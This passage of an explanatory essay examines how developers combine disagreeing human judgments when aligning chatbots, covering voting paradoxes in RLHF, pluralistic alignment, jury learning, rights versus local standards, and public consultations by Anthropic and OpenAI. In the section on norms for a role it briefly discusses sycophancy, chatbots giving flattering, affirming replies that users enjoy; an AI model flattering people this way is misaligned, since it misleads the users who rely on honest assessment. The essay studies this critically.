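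Near-duplicates can cause a similar problem. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group would rather eat at a Chinese restaurant than an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. A chatbot often produces several nearly identical replies, so this could easily happen in training. Conitzer and colleagues warn that standard RLHF methods can implicitly use the Borda count, which is badly affected by near-duplicates.

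The theorem assumes that people give rankings. A developer can avoid it by averaging scores instead, but must then assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's. The theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. In the joke example, all three groups could place the replies on one line from sharp joke to refusal, and each group liked a reply less the further it was from their favourite. Majority voting can't produce a cycle when an odd number of voters all have preferences of that kind, so a shared ordering of outputs, like the one in the trolley dilemmas, would make the developer's task easier.

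People may also exaggerate. Suppose two raters give a reply 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. An honest rating gives an average of 5, but if the third rater enters 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to their real view. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating achieves nothing. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but campaigners in a public consultation might.

### Keeping more than one answer

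Pluralists question whether a developer must choose one population's judgment as the standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population would. If 70% of people would advise a user to confront a friend and 30% would advise waiting, the model recommends confrontation 70% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but less suitable for giving advice, because each user gets one answer at random and doesn't learn that there was another. The model could also give dangerous advice 5% of the time because 5% of people would.

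An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. The user with the difficult friend would read the case for confronting the friend and the case for waiting. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, so disagreement about which answer is best can become disagreement about which answers to include.

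A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when the situation calls for it, so the standard could vary by country, community or user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as one form of steerability. Varying the standard suits matters of taste, such as how blunt a reply should be. It works less well when one person's preferred reply affects someone else, or when a developer assumes that users share the views typical of their country.

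Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. They note that this could divide people unnecessarily and that the systems might come into conflict. Separate systems also aren't always possible, since a national government that uses AI to deal with its citizens may need one system for all of them.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that keeps the disagreement in the data but still produces a verdict. A developer allocates the seats on an imaginary jury to people with chosen characteristics. For example, a website that moderates comments about disability could give six of twelve seats to disabled people, as long as some disabled people had labelled the original data.

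The system models how each annotator rates comments. It draws annotators at random to fill the jury seats, predicts each one's rating of the new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this many times with different jurors and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. The developer can also see how jurors voted and what a different jury would have decided.

Predicting individuals' ratings instead of groups' is sensible, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that a person's earlier ratings predict their later ones much better than demographic details do. The developer must also state whose judgment counts, which is hidden in an ordinary majority label. But the jurors' votes are only predicted, without any juror seeing the comment, and the jury can't include anyone from a population that never labelled the data. The method also can't show whether disabled people should have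 three, six or all twelve seats.

### Local standards and human rights

If standards vary by place, some may permit abuse. Suppose 65% of raters in one country accept a chatbot that helps a man read his wife's private messages. The indexed claim that most people there find the reply acceptable would be correct, but a developer who adopted the local standard would help the man spy on her. A government could also demand that a chatbot refuse to discuss the government's critics, and cite local ratings from people who were afraid to object.

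Defenders of human rights reply that some protections should not depend on a vote. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, includes rights to privacy, free expression and freedom from torture. On this view, a wife's claim to privacy doesn't weaken when more of her neighbours disapprove of it. Ratings can still set a chatbot's tone or manners, but only within the limits that rights impose.

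Relativists answer that the limits also came from particular people. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that the planned Universal Declaration of Human Rights might express only Western values. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations voted on it, and eight countries abstained. Rights are also general and can conflict, so somebody has to interpret them. If a company in California interprets them, users elsewhere may see its rulings as another foreign standard.

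Two principles in Anthropic's early constitution could conflict. One, drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, favoured the reply most respectful of freedom of religion. The other favoured the reply least likely to offend any non-Western cultural tradition. If a user asks whether people should be free to leave their religion, a clear yes follows the first principle but may violate the second.

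The relativists' answer is strong against a long list of rights that one company interprets alone, but weaker against a short list of serious wrongs. A wife is as much a member of the local population as her husband, so deferring to the majority means siding with some members of a culture against others. But a short list leaves most disputes open, such as how blunt a chatbot should be, because human rights don't cover them.

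### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Another proposal would change what raters are asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticises the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, describes how to pursue a set of preferences consistently but can't show which preferences are morally acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. In their view, everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on those standards.

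People may prefer behaviour that they think is wrong. A client might prefer an accountant who hides some of the client's income, yet agree that accountants shouldn't do this. A student might enjoy a tutor's flattery and still think that tutors should point out mistakes. A developer who asks raters "Which reply do you prefer?" measures what they enjoy, while asking "What should a tutor say here?" comes closer to measuring what they think is right.

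This fits the reply by Cheng and her co-authors that the right baseline for sycophancy depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play. It also explains why even a universal preference for affirming answers wouldn't show that chatbots ought to give them.

But people can disagree about roles too. Two of the psychiatrists, for example, disagreed about whether a chatbot should always remind users that it is an AI. Accountants and tutors have long-established duties, while a general-purpose assistant may act as an editor, a friend and a source of medical information within an hour. If the negotiations fail, the developer again needs a rule for combining conflicting views. Asking about norms therefore improves the evidence, but someone still has to choose whose judgment sets the standard.

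### Anthropic's public constitution

Developers have begun to ask the public directly which rules AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who already knew something about generative AI. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and rules they considered irrelevant.

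The researchers used a computer to sort participants into two groups by how they voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. With $p_{sg}$ for the share of group $g$ that agrees with statement $s$, the score is

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} p_{sg}.$$

A statement needed a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.74 and pass. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, it would score 0.48 and fail, even if most participants supported it.

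*Alignment as Jurisprudence* criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. This criticism is only partly fair, because the formula lets either group block a statement. But the formula protects only groups that the computer detects, so a minority too small to form its own cluster gets no special protection. The score depends on the number of groups as well. If a third group also agreed at 86%, the score would fall to 0.64 and the statement would fail.

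About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Two statements failed because the groups disagreed about them. One would have told the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and the other to put individual liberty before collective welfare. A proposal not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed because too few people supported it. The researchers also removed a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do this.

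The process therefore left out the disputes that most needed a decision. Users will still ask the model about liberty and welfare, and its other principles and training will determine its answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they also left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles they adopted.

They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and performed about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. It was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. If so, participants had asked for an impartial assistant instead of one that shared their views, which supports the distinction between preferences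 and norms for a role.

This was a research model, but Anthropic said in its Claude 3 model card (2024) that it had added a principle on disability rights based on this research.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation on these rules with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and a third lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible replies to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

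OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that data rather than from the written rules. An average could also hide much lower agreement in one country.

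Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe what happened to three of the proposals.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its topic | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale political targeting |
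| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified an existing rule. The other two had substantial support among participants, but OpenAI put its own assessment of the risks first. It had a good reason to do so for tailored political messages, because participants compared replies to one prompt at a time and couldn't see what might happen if campaigns sent millions of such messages. Those messages would also affect voters who had never used the chatbot. But a company can use this kind of argument to reject almost anything it dislikes, so it matters whether outsiders can check the evidence.

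### A record of the disagreements

OpenAI's consultation focused on preferences that participants shared, but in January 2026 OpenAI released more data on where they disagreed. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria that the same participants rated or wrote for 986 prompts. A criterion might be "give arguments on both sides", which participants rated from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this).

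The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the group's dominant views.

One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on average wanted the chatbot to object clearly on moral grounds, but they also wanted a neutral tone that didn't scold. The short version leaves out both criteria. Under it, the chatbot should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the benefits of hiring women and not encourage adverts aimed only at men. A developer who used only the short version wouldn't learn that participants had conflicting wishes about whether to condemn the manager.

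Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new replies with 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria only a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering for about 75% of pairs. The short version of the criteria did as well as the full one on both measures, so a developer who checked only how well the criteria predicted people's choices would see no reason to keep the minority views.

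OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. But in the 2025 consultation, OpenAI decided which of the participants' advice to follow, and it didn't ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI could go back to them with each proposal it rejected, explain why, and publish how many still disagreed.
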